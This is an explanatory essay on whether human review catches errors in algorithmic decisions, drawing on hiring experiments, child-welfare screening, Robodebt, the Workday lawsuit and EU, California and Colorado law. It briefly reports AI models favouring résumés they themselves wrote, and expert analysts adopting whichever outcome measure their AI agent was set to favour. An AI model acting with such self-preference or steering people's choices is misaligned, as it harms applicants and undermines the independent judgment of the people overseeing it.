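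### Biased advice about job applicants

In one survey, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). Such review is meant partly to catch discrimination. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does with 528 people in the United States, who screened résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper.

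In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people for interview. Two candidates were white, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The four qualified candidates had work histories that other people had rated as about equally good. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to favour one racial group by two to one. Some rounds had no AI advice. In others, participants saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers set the moderate bias to match the bias they had measured in real language models.

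Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no advice or neutral advice, but followed the bias when the advice was biased. For high-status jobs, when the tool favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time. Participants favoured white candidates in 90% of their choices when the tool recommended only white candidates, and in 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. In some conditions, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor moved towards them.

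The design makes it easy to defer to the tool, though. If four candidates are equally good, its recommendation is a convenient tiebreaker, and following it does not lower the quality of the hire. The participants were also online volunteers rather than recruiters, although previous hiring experience made no noticeable difference. The experiment does not show that people would choose a weak white candidate over a strong Black one because a tool recommended the white candidate.

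The study shows why a reviewer may be the wrong person to look for discrimination. Each set of three choices was defensible by itself, and the bias appears only when someone adds up the choices across many rounds. A recruiter who reviews one vacancy at a time never sees that total. Lead author Kyra Wilson said that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

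Wilson and colleagues also tested a remedy by having some participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect social groups with ideas such as high status. Employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking the test first raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job by about 13%, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant, so the remedy is promising but unproven.

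### Why explanations can increase deference

A natural response is to have the tool give a rationale for its recommendations, so that reviewers can spot bad reasoning. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested this, run by researchers at Harvard Business School and other institutions. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals entered in a 2024 health equity challenge run by MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. They decided whether each proposal was good enough for the next round, either without help, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), describes the set-up in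 more detail.

Evaluators with AI advice were 19% more likely to agree with the model, especially when it recommended rejection. In the earlier version, seeing a rationale made no difference when the model rejected a proposal on objective criteria, but evaluators who saw one followed rejections on subjective criteria 12 percentage points more often. The experts were as susceptible as the volunteers.

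The extra agreement did not make evaluators more accurate. Lane and colleagues report that evaluators with either kind of advice did better than those without any, but that adding a rationale did not improve quality and may have led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an August 2026 account by the consultancy Okoone, is more negative about explanations. It reports that recommendations alone brought evaluators closer to the verdicts of four experts, but that adding an explanation removed this improvement.

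A rationale can persuade without informing because a language model produces its verdict and its rationale by the same process, and will write an equally fluent rationale for a wrong verdict. Coherent text therefore doesn't show an evaluator that the verdict is right. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators nevertheless used coherence as a shortcut, and were more likely to agree when the narrative was persuasive and its verdicts on different criteria were consistent. A rationale also gives a busy person a ready-made justification for doing what the model recommends.

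In the formula, such a rationale lowers both *c* and *f*. An experiment summarised by Science to Startup found that narrative explanations increased reliance on AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. Its exploratory results also suggest that the more persuasive narratives made people worse at telling when the AI was right, which would raise the break-even rate as well. Green cites studies in which older kinds of explanation made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at detecting its errors. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, explanations made no significant difference to performance.

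An explanation could still help if it pointed to something the reviewer could check. A recruiter can use the résumé to check a claim that an applicant has no sales experience, but not a claim that the applicant seems unlikely to fit in. This may be why the rationales had more influence on subjective criteria.

### Child-welfare staff who caught errors

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff need a supervisor's approval to skip investigating some of the highest-risk reports. After the launch, the county discovered that a glitch had fed wrong inputs into the model, so staff had sometimes seen a score that was too high or too low. Deliberately showing staff wrong scores would have been unethical because real children were involved,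 but the glitch allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to recalculate the scores and compare them with what the staff had done.

The staff used the tool. They still investigated about 45% of reports, but after the launch they investigated more of the high-risk reports and fewer of the low-risk ones. But they didn't always follow it. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Overall, their decisions matched the correct scores, which they had never seen, better than they matched the displayed scores.

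Staff did less well when the tool wrongly exaggerated the risk. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it flagged by mistake, so they were more sceptical of the mistaken flags but still followed most of them. These figures don't measure *c* and *f*, because the score is only one consideration and a correct high score doesn't mean that an investigation is the right decision.

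A "correct" score here is also only what the model would have produced with the right inputs, and the model could be wrong. But there is some independent evidence that staff made good choices. Investigators later visited the families and decided whether to offer services. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they offered services in more than half of the cases where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

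De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why review worked here, but they offer likely reasons. Staff heard the original call and could open the county's records, which showed the correct history even when the model's inputs were wrong. They had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. The tool also showed only a score, without an explanation, which may have encouraged them to look at the records themselves. An explanation might have helped them notice the faulty inputs, or it might have led them to trust the tool's summary and stop checking.

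Research on courts also supports this. *Man and machine*, the 2026 review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also describes a 2025 study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm. Giving a model the additional information available to the judges improved its predictions of these successful judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the others'. The sample is small, but this suggests that the successful judges were picking out the relevant parts of the extra information, while the others were reacting to noise.

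There is still little evidence from real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight either measures artificial checking tasks in controlled studies or is largely conceptual. Laboratory results may understate how well human reviewers perform, because a volunteer assessing an invented résumé has less reason to be careful than someone deciding whether a child is safe. They may also overstate it, because volunteers don't review 200 files a week while a manager tracks their output.

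### Green's case against relying on oversight

Laws and official guidance often permit a government algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Green collected 41 such policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concludes that most of the evidence suggests none of these three approaches protects people.

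Green then argues that if reviewers can't reliably catch errors, requiring human review makes a bad tool look safe. Officials and the public accept a tool they might have refused because a person will be checking it. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation and the technology companies blamed the operators, although police leadership had adopted a system that the chief himself admitted was wrong 96% of the time. Elish describes this pattern as a moral crumple zone, and Green adds that the oversight rule itself helps create it.

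Green also thinks the rules require something contradictory. Agencies adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes, which can be harder than making the predictions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence.

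Green would shift the burden to the agency that wants to use an algorithm by requiring it to justify the algorithm in writing first. Green would forbid some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate they became. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most or all of the work. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

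An agency that plans to rely on reviewers would have to show that they can do the job. It would need to run experiments on laypeople first, then on the officials who would use the tool. It would also need a plan for monitoring the officials afterwards, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model for this is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

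Allegheny County is the obvious counterexample to the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Green acknowledges it but cites other studies in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse. The case also raises a problem for his alternative, because the glitch affected inputs in the running system, and a study of a correctly working tool before adoption could have missed it. The staff on the phones were compensating for the glitch before anyone had diagnosed it. Monitoring, which Green also wants, might have found the fault eventually, but a family under investigation needs someone to notice it immediately.

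Another objection is that, in the mixed cases, Green would have people decide without the algorithm until there is good evidence. In the pooled experiments, people with AI did considerably better than people alone. If the same is true in a government office, claimants get worse decisions while researchers complete their studies. Green could answer that an average over laboratory tasks is no evidence for a particular tool, and that several government algorithms have had very high error rates. Both points are fair, and they support testing each tool quickly more than they support a presumption in either direction.

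His strongest point is that human review, however good, doesn't address objections to the system itself. Someone who objects to police facial recognition because it extends surveillance will not be reassured that officers now catch its errors. Perfect review would make such a system more accurate and harder to oppose. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that debates about oversight concentrate on the operator, when it is equally important whether the person affected can understand and challenge the decision. An operator's good judgment doesn't guarantee that the person can do either.

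### Conditions in which review works

Of the conditions under which human review helps, independent information has the best support. The hotline staff had the call and the county's records, while the students in Zurich had only the information given to the model, and their corrections missed the largest errors. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI were more accurate than either alone because the two made different kinds of mistake. A language model acting as a simulated reviewer has the same limitation as the Zurich students if it only rereads the scoring tool's file, and it may also share the tool's mistakes if it comes from the same developer. If it can read a transcript of the call or check the records, it has at least some of the information the hotline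 staff had.

Reviewers' independence also depends on when they see the algorithm's decision. Green considers it promising to have them make a preliminary decision first, because experiments have found that this improves the combined result. However, this takes as long as deciding without the tool, which removes much of the reason for buying it.

Reviewers need enough time to use the information, though extra time helps little if they have nothing further to check. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on automated advice. In the MIT Solve experiment, mouse tracking showed that evaluators who clicked more on a recommendation to reject a proposal on objective grounds were more likely to override it. This is consistent with closer inspection leading to more independence, but evaluators who already had doubts may simply have clicked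 more.

Authority means being able to override a decision without being penalised. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers know they may override, and that overriding not harm their careers where managers measure how many cases they process. The hotline staff overrode about a third of the mandatory flags even though each override needed a supervisor's approval, so a modest obstacle doesn't necessarily stop people. Stronger obstacles can deter overrides, as in the Polish job centres, where some managers discouraged or forbade them.

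The case for feedback is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker. Sele and Chugunova gave participants no feedback, because in many real uses of such tools nobody can tell right away whether a prediction was correct. The hotline staff had years of practice without the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start after it was introduced will be as good at questioning it. Green warns that skills can deteriorate once a machine takes over part of a job.

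Reviewers can get feedback from cases with known errors, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including in training. An agency could also mix such cases into ordinary work to estimate *c* and *f* for its own reviewers, as long as it intercepts the cases before they affect anyone. Suppose it plants 100 wrong decisions and 1,000 right ones over several months, and the reviewers change 40 of the wrong ones and 60 of the right ones. Then *c* is 40%, *f* is 6%, and the break-even rate is about 13%. If audits show that the tool is wrong in only 8% of cases, the agency should change its review process or review fewer cases.

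## Where people sit in automated hiring and benefits screening

The break-even calculation was based on a reviewer checking every decision. Few employers with 1,000 applicants can afford that, so the effect of human review in hiring depends heavily on which applications reviewers check.

### From CV to rejection

Parsing software first reads the CV and copies employers, dates and qualifications into separate fields. The applicant may then have to answer fixed questions, such as whether they have the right to work in the country, and a "no" ends the application. The tool then gives each CV a score for how well it matches the job description and ranks the applicants by score. The recruiter sees the ranked list on a dashboard, often with a short summary of each person, and picks some for interview. The rest get a rejection or hear nothing.

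A mistake at one step carries over to the next. If the parser misreads the dates of a job, the tool may mark an applicant down for a career gap that never happened. The CV would show the mistake, but a recruiter who reads only the score and summary has no reason to open it.

Employers mostly use automated hiring tools early, before an applicant meets anyone, according to *Key findings*, part of a March 2026 report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Employers use them for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate jobs, where most CVs are thin. In one of the ICO's examples, a company gets about 10,000 applications for 100 places and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take a personality assessment. Other tools score written answers, games or interview transcripts, so software may assess an applicant several times before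 a person does.

### The 950 files below the line

Suppose that a good recruiter with unlimited time would choose 50 of the 1,000 applicants, and that the tool's top 50 includes 35 of them. The tool has then made 30 mistakes, because it has wrongly included 15 people and wrongly excluded 15 others. A recruiter who opens only the top 50 files can correct at most half of these mistakes, even with perfect judgment, because the 15 wrongly excluded people are among the 950 whose files are never opened.

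The recruiter might fill the 15 free places by reading further down the list, and so reach the applicant at rank 71. This helps people who narrowly missed the cut-off, but not someone ranked 800th because of a parsing error. The employer also gets a one-sided impression of the tool, because recruiters see the weak candidates it promotes but don't see the strong ones it rejects.

For its main report, *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers, who took part voluntarily, between March 2025 and January 2026. Most regarded their tools as decision support, because a manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward. But the chapter *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the ICO often found evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a manager trained to review every score concentrates on candidates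 marked green, looks at some marked amber, and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. Because these employers volunteered to talk to a regulator, they are probably not the most careless ones. The ICO did not audit them or study what happened to applicants, so nobody knows how many good candidates they lost.

This seems to conflict with the University of Washington's figure that 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools don't reject applicants without human review. But the organisations in that survey were reporting their own practice, and selecting 950 unread applications and clicking "reject" could count as human review.

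Other surveys give very different numbers. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 65% of employers said AI rejects some candidates before any human review. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, only 6% of hiring managers said AI can advance or reject people with limited human review. Wording can greatly change what a figure means. HR Tech Feed's *Survey* reports that three in four companies let AI reject candidates without human review. The trade publication HR Dive cites what appear to be the same answers, from nearly 1,400 full-time workers, but describes the rejections as "based on AI recommendations", so a person may have approved them.

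Emexmag's *Myth Busted* shows how an employer can have no automatic rejections and still leave most applications unread. It reports interviews with 25 American recruiters, 92% of whom said their systems don't automatically reject CVs for their content or format. The article instead attributes the problem to the volume of applications, since one recruiter cannot read thousands for a single job. The share of rejected applications that somebody opened would be more useful than any of these figures.

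### What the score predicts

Whether an applicant falls above or below the line also depends on the employer's earlier value judgment that a good employee is one who stays two years. Such a choice can go wrong even when the predictions are accurate. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. More accurate cost predictions would not have solved this, because the designers had chosen to predict costs instead of illness.

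Once the employer has chosen to predict who stays, it also has to decide what treatment the prediction should assume, because past records reflect how the firm treated people. Suppose it gave a mentor to every new hire returning from a career gap, and 80% of them stayed two years, when only 60% would have stayed without one. A tool trained on these records will predict 80%, which is too high if the firm has since stopped the mentoring. If the firm had instead treated these hires badly but now intends to treat them well, the estimate would be too low. The choice of which treatment to assume depends partly on what the employer thinks it owes its staff.

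Zhang and Coston call this problem decision dependency. In their notation, *X* is the recorded information about a person, *Y* is the recorded outcome, and *Y*(0) is the outcome the person would have had without the intervention, which here is mentoring. Ordinary training estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome under past decisions. The employer that has stopped mentoring needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*]. It can estimate this from past hires who had no mentor if enough of them have similar records and nothing missing from the records affected both who got a mentor and who stayed. If every returner had a mentor, the employer cannot make this estimate from its records.

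Language models now write the code for such tools, and may make this choice without anyone noticing. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build predictors for child welfare, healthcare and employment. Without a hint, the six older models dealt with decision dependency in 20% of employment responses and in no child welfare or healthcare responses. The five newer models did so in 78% of employment responses, 23% of child welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the prompt gave the target, the necessary assumption and the method, the models handled it correctly in 99–100% of responses. They could therefore carry out the choice once a person had made it, but people may not make it themselves. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts picked the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

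### Ten applications with the same CV

Privacy International, a London-based charity, tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026 and published the results in July. Its *Technical Annex* (2026) explains the method. Two staff members each wrote a plain CV, one for a legal officer job and one for a technologist job. The charity posted ten identical adverts for each job and sent the same CV to all ten.

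Privacy International reports in *Humanless Resources?* that Talenteria scored the legal CV anywhere from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologist applications the same 28% match.

Talenteria also lets employers sort candidates automatically by score. The charity set it to reject anyone below 6 and to send those from 6 to 9 to interview. Two of the ten identical legal applications scored below 6, so the rule should have rejected them and advanced the other eight. The sorting also failed. It left those two and one other uncategorised, and it rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

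If repeat scores vary this much, the applicant at rank 71 may have missed an interview by chance. In its reply to the charity, Talenteria (2026) points out that qualified recruiters may also weigh the same CV differently. But random variation in a software tool's scores is easy to reduce. An employer could score every CV ten times and average the results, which would cut the random spread by about two-thirds if the errors are independent. Averaging would not correct mistakes that the tool makes every time.

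Some of the tool's other mistakes were of the same kind. One test question asked which programming languages the candidate knew, and the expected answer was Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript. The candidate listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL, and got one star out of four and the verdict "No match". JS usually means JavaScript, so the answer included three of the five expected languages. Talenteria replied that employers should use these questions for strict requirements such as work permits, but the trial version's set-up page didn't explain that.

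During the tests, a recruiter could watch a recorded interview, read its transcript and move the candidate to another folder, but could not change the score. The charity worried that a second recruiter might see a low score in the "accept" folder and assume that a colleague had made a mistake. Talenteria has since let recruiters replace the score, switched to newer OpenAI models and made its criteria more specific to each job, so its scores may vary less now. Manatal did not reply. The tests show that identical applications can get different results, but they used two CVs and free trial accounts, so they can't show how often this affects real applicants.

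### CVs written by language models

The charity also asked ChatGPT to write a CV for each staff member, giving it their past jobs and the full text of the advert. Both platforms scored these CVs higher than the ones the staff had written, although ChatGPT had left blanks in them. The technologist's CV had "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" in place of a degree. On Talenteria, the largest gap was 3.67 points out of 10, but that compares the highest score for a ChatGPT CV with the lowest score for a human one.

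Talenteria denies deliberately favouring AI-written CVs. It says a CV closely tailored to a job description may score higher because it contains more matching words, and the charity accepts that this may be the reason. The test can't show whether the system favours AI-written CVs or just rewards matching words, because ChatGPT tailored its CVs to the advert and the staff wrote minimal ones.

Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang tested this more directly in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025). They found that language models favored résumés they had written over those written by people or other models, even after controlling for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Matching keywords may therefore explain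 only part of the advantage.

### Recruiters who search beyond the list

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact 15 to 25 people about each vacancy. Since 2023, a tool has shown them 100 recommended candidates first. They can skip this list, or use it and then search the whole database themselves. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared the results for women and men across 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex.

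They divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for available men. A ratio of 1 means that women and men were equally likely to be contacted, and 0.8 means that women were four-fifths as likely as men.

| How candidates were found | Ratio of women's chance to men's |
|---|---|
| The tool's top picks, with no human selection | 0.699 |
| Recruiter's own search, skipping the list | 0.813 |
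| List and own search combined | 0.854 |
| – from the list | 0.791 |
| – from the search after using the list | 0.876 |

Recruiters who used the list picked a group from it that was more balanced than the tool's top picks. They then found a still more balanced group by searching the database. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the participants who followed biased advice could choose only among the five résumés they were shown and could not search for others.

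Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest lists, but the advantage over manual search is small and may have another cause. Recruiters chose when to use the tool's list, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The tool's top picks were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used the list (0.710) than for all vacancies (0.699), so the two groups of vacancies probably differed. The paper's text gives the advantage as 0.063, which is actually the gap between manual search after using the list and manual search without it. The averages give an advantage of 0.041.

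It is also unclear why using the list would make a later search fairer. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not, but Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in the search results, which makes that hard to do on purpose.

A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination either, because the comparison covers everyone with a CV online, whether or not they suit the job. If most vacancies are in trades where few women work, the ratio will be below 1 even if recruiters are fair. Results for separate occupations partly address this. Among people whose CVs Jobindex classed under electrician, women were still 0.59 times as likely as men to be contacted, and recruiters favoured women in 13 of 87 categories. But two people in the same category can have very different qualifications.

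### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit may help settle who is responsible when recruiters read only part of a list of applicants. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its system for recommending applicants disadvantages people because of their race, age or disability. As Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains, he argues that Workday acted as an agent for the employers who used its software, not that it was his employer.

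In May 2025 a federal court in San Francisco provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim against Workday, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In summer 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, let the claims under California law proceed and refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claim, according to the case history in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

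More than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", because recruiters and managers at each employer choose whom to reject. Workday also argues that, for most of the people who joined, no evidence shows that its AI features ever scored or ranked them. Each employer decides whether to switch those features on.

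The court has not ruled on these arguments. Workday is right that recruiters' involvement may vary from one employer to another, which is a reason to doubt that one trial could cover everyone. But a recruiter's formal power to reject people doesn't show that the recruiter read their applications. Applicants can't find out for themselves whether a recruiter read theirs, because the rejection email can be the same either way.

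Workday also says that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applicants for any popular job would be rejected or hear nothing even if the features changed which applicants those were.

### Robodebt

Someone who depends on government benefits cannot turn to another provider the way a rejected job applicant can try another employer. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from current and former welfare recipients on the mistaken basis that they had under-reported their earnings. In July 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

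The software used a fixed rule, not machine learning. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depended on the amount. The software compared these reports with the annual pay that employers had declared to the tax office. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't supply payslips or other details, the software spread the declared pay evenly across the period of employment, often the whole year, and recalculated the benefit for each fortnight.

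For example, a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no earnings while claiming. Her annual pay is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight, so the software counts A$500 of unreported earnings in each fortnight of her claim. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned (a simplified version of the real rules), it calculates a debt of A$3,250, although she owes nothing.

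Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year and could ask employers for payslips. The online system started about 20,000 cases a week, and in most of them no officer checked the debt before the recipient heard about it. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, found that the first letters had left out the compliance team's phone number. Managers told staff in benefits offices to send people with questions to the website. These staff had little power to correct a false debt, even when the person brought payslips. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the royal commission that she had warned her superiors about the errors.

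Recipients could ask the department for a review and then appeal to an independent tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that an average could not prove a debt, because the law based benefits on what a person had earned in each fortnight. He ruled the same way in later cases. The department did not challenge his rulings at the tribunal's higher level, where a decision would have been public. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, which didn't bind the department in other cases. People could therefore win their appeals while the software kept applying the same rule to everyone else.

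Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging would not comply with the law. The government conceded this only in November 2019, after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. By then it had wrongly demanded more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

Robodebt partly supports Huq's preference for audits over individual appeals. Appeals found the fault more than two years before the government admitted it, but Carney could set aside only the debts before him, and the officials who could have suspended the rule kept using it.

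## What the law accepts as human involvement

Lawmakers can exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions if a person took enough part in it, or they can let someone harmed by an automated decision ask a person to reconsider it. In both cases they have to define what the person must do, because otherwise a recruiter could reject 950 unread applications with one click and that would count as human involvement.

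EU data protection law and California's privacy rules use human involvement in both ways. Colorado's new law focuses on reconsideration after a bad outcome. The EU's AI Act instead requires companies to build risky systems so that people can supervise them.

### Decisions based "solely" on software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

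This right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it would be easy to avoid if any human signature counted as involvement. Guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators endorsed in 2018 therefore require more than a token gesture. The person reviewing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice made the right harder to avoid in another way. A bank had refused someone a loan after a German credit agency, SCHUFA, gave them a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal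 counted as the decision, the applicant couldn't get an explanation from either company, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it.

The same reasoning could apply to the employer with 1,000 applicants. If it rejects nearly everyone ranked below 50th, the ranking may be the decision, even though a recruiter sends the rejections. But the Court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it, so an employer that regularly picks people from further down the list can't be sure whether its ranking counts as the decision.

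According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, the automated decision provisions in the UK's version of the GDPR apply when a system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. In its recruitment review, the ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that employers who regarded their tools as decision support were in practice making solely automated decisions.

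Uber's case was simpler, because the Dutch data protection authority found that no person had taken part in the decisions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national regulators coordinate, summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for these decisions and for telling drivers too little about them. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

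### California's three-part test

California's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply to technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must meet three conditions:

- know how to interpret and use the output
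- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If a recruiter does all this for every applicant, the rules don't apply to the tool. The rules cover only companies that have yearly revenue above about $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

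The second condition is the hardest for the employer with 1,000 applicants to meet. A recruiter who reads 50 files has not analysed any other information about the remaining 950 people. If a person's role falls short of "human involvement", the rules, as copied in myctrl.tools' *7220(c)(5)(B)*, require the business to explain what that person does in the process.

A business covered by the rules must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human reviewer. But Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that employers use solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, provided the tools work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. A typing test would probably qualify. It is doubtful that a prediction of whether someone will stay two years measures ability, so what an employer chooses to measure may also determine whether rejected applicants can have a person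 review the decision.

### Colorado's presumption that a score mattered

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on the same day. It covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, with some exemptions. It has no minimum company size and leaves out advertising, search and content moderation.

Colorado's law applies if a tool's output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. If a recruiter is careful, a tool can fall outside California's rules but remain under Colorado's, because a score can influence a recruiter who also reads the file.

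A rejected applicant could hardly prove that a score influenced a recruiter. The state attorney general dealt with this in rules adopted on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence such as the following:

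- The decision maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output.
- The decision maker had enough time for that review, and the authority and expertise to do it.
- The employer made a decision that didn't match the output.

In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples and interviews every candidate, but also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, though the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

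A successful rebuttal means only that the law doesn't cover the tool's role in that decision. It doesn't show that the decision was fair or free of discrimination.

Such evidence is of little use to the employer with 1,000 applicants, because the law gives rights to people who receive an adverse outcome. Evidence that a recruiter spent five minutes on each of the top 50 applicants doesn't show human involvement in rejecting the applicant ranked 71st. If nobody looked at her score, the presumption in Staney's quotation may not arise, but she has little need for it, because the ranking alone kept her from an interview.

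### What the reviewer must know, see and be able to change

Colorado's statute defines "meaningful human review" in more detail than the other laws. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must be trained for the task. They must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not default to the system's output. The employer must also give the reviewer enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. Companies don't have to reveal source code or model weights.

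These requirements resemble the conditions under which the Allegheny County hotline staff caught errors. A reviewer who saw only the score and a summary would not meet the Colorado definition if the application itself was available.

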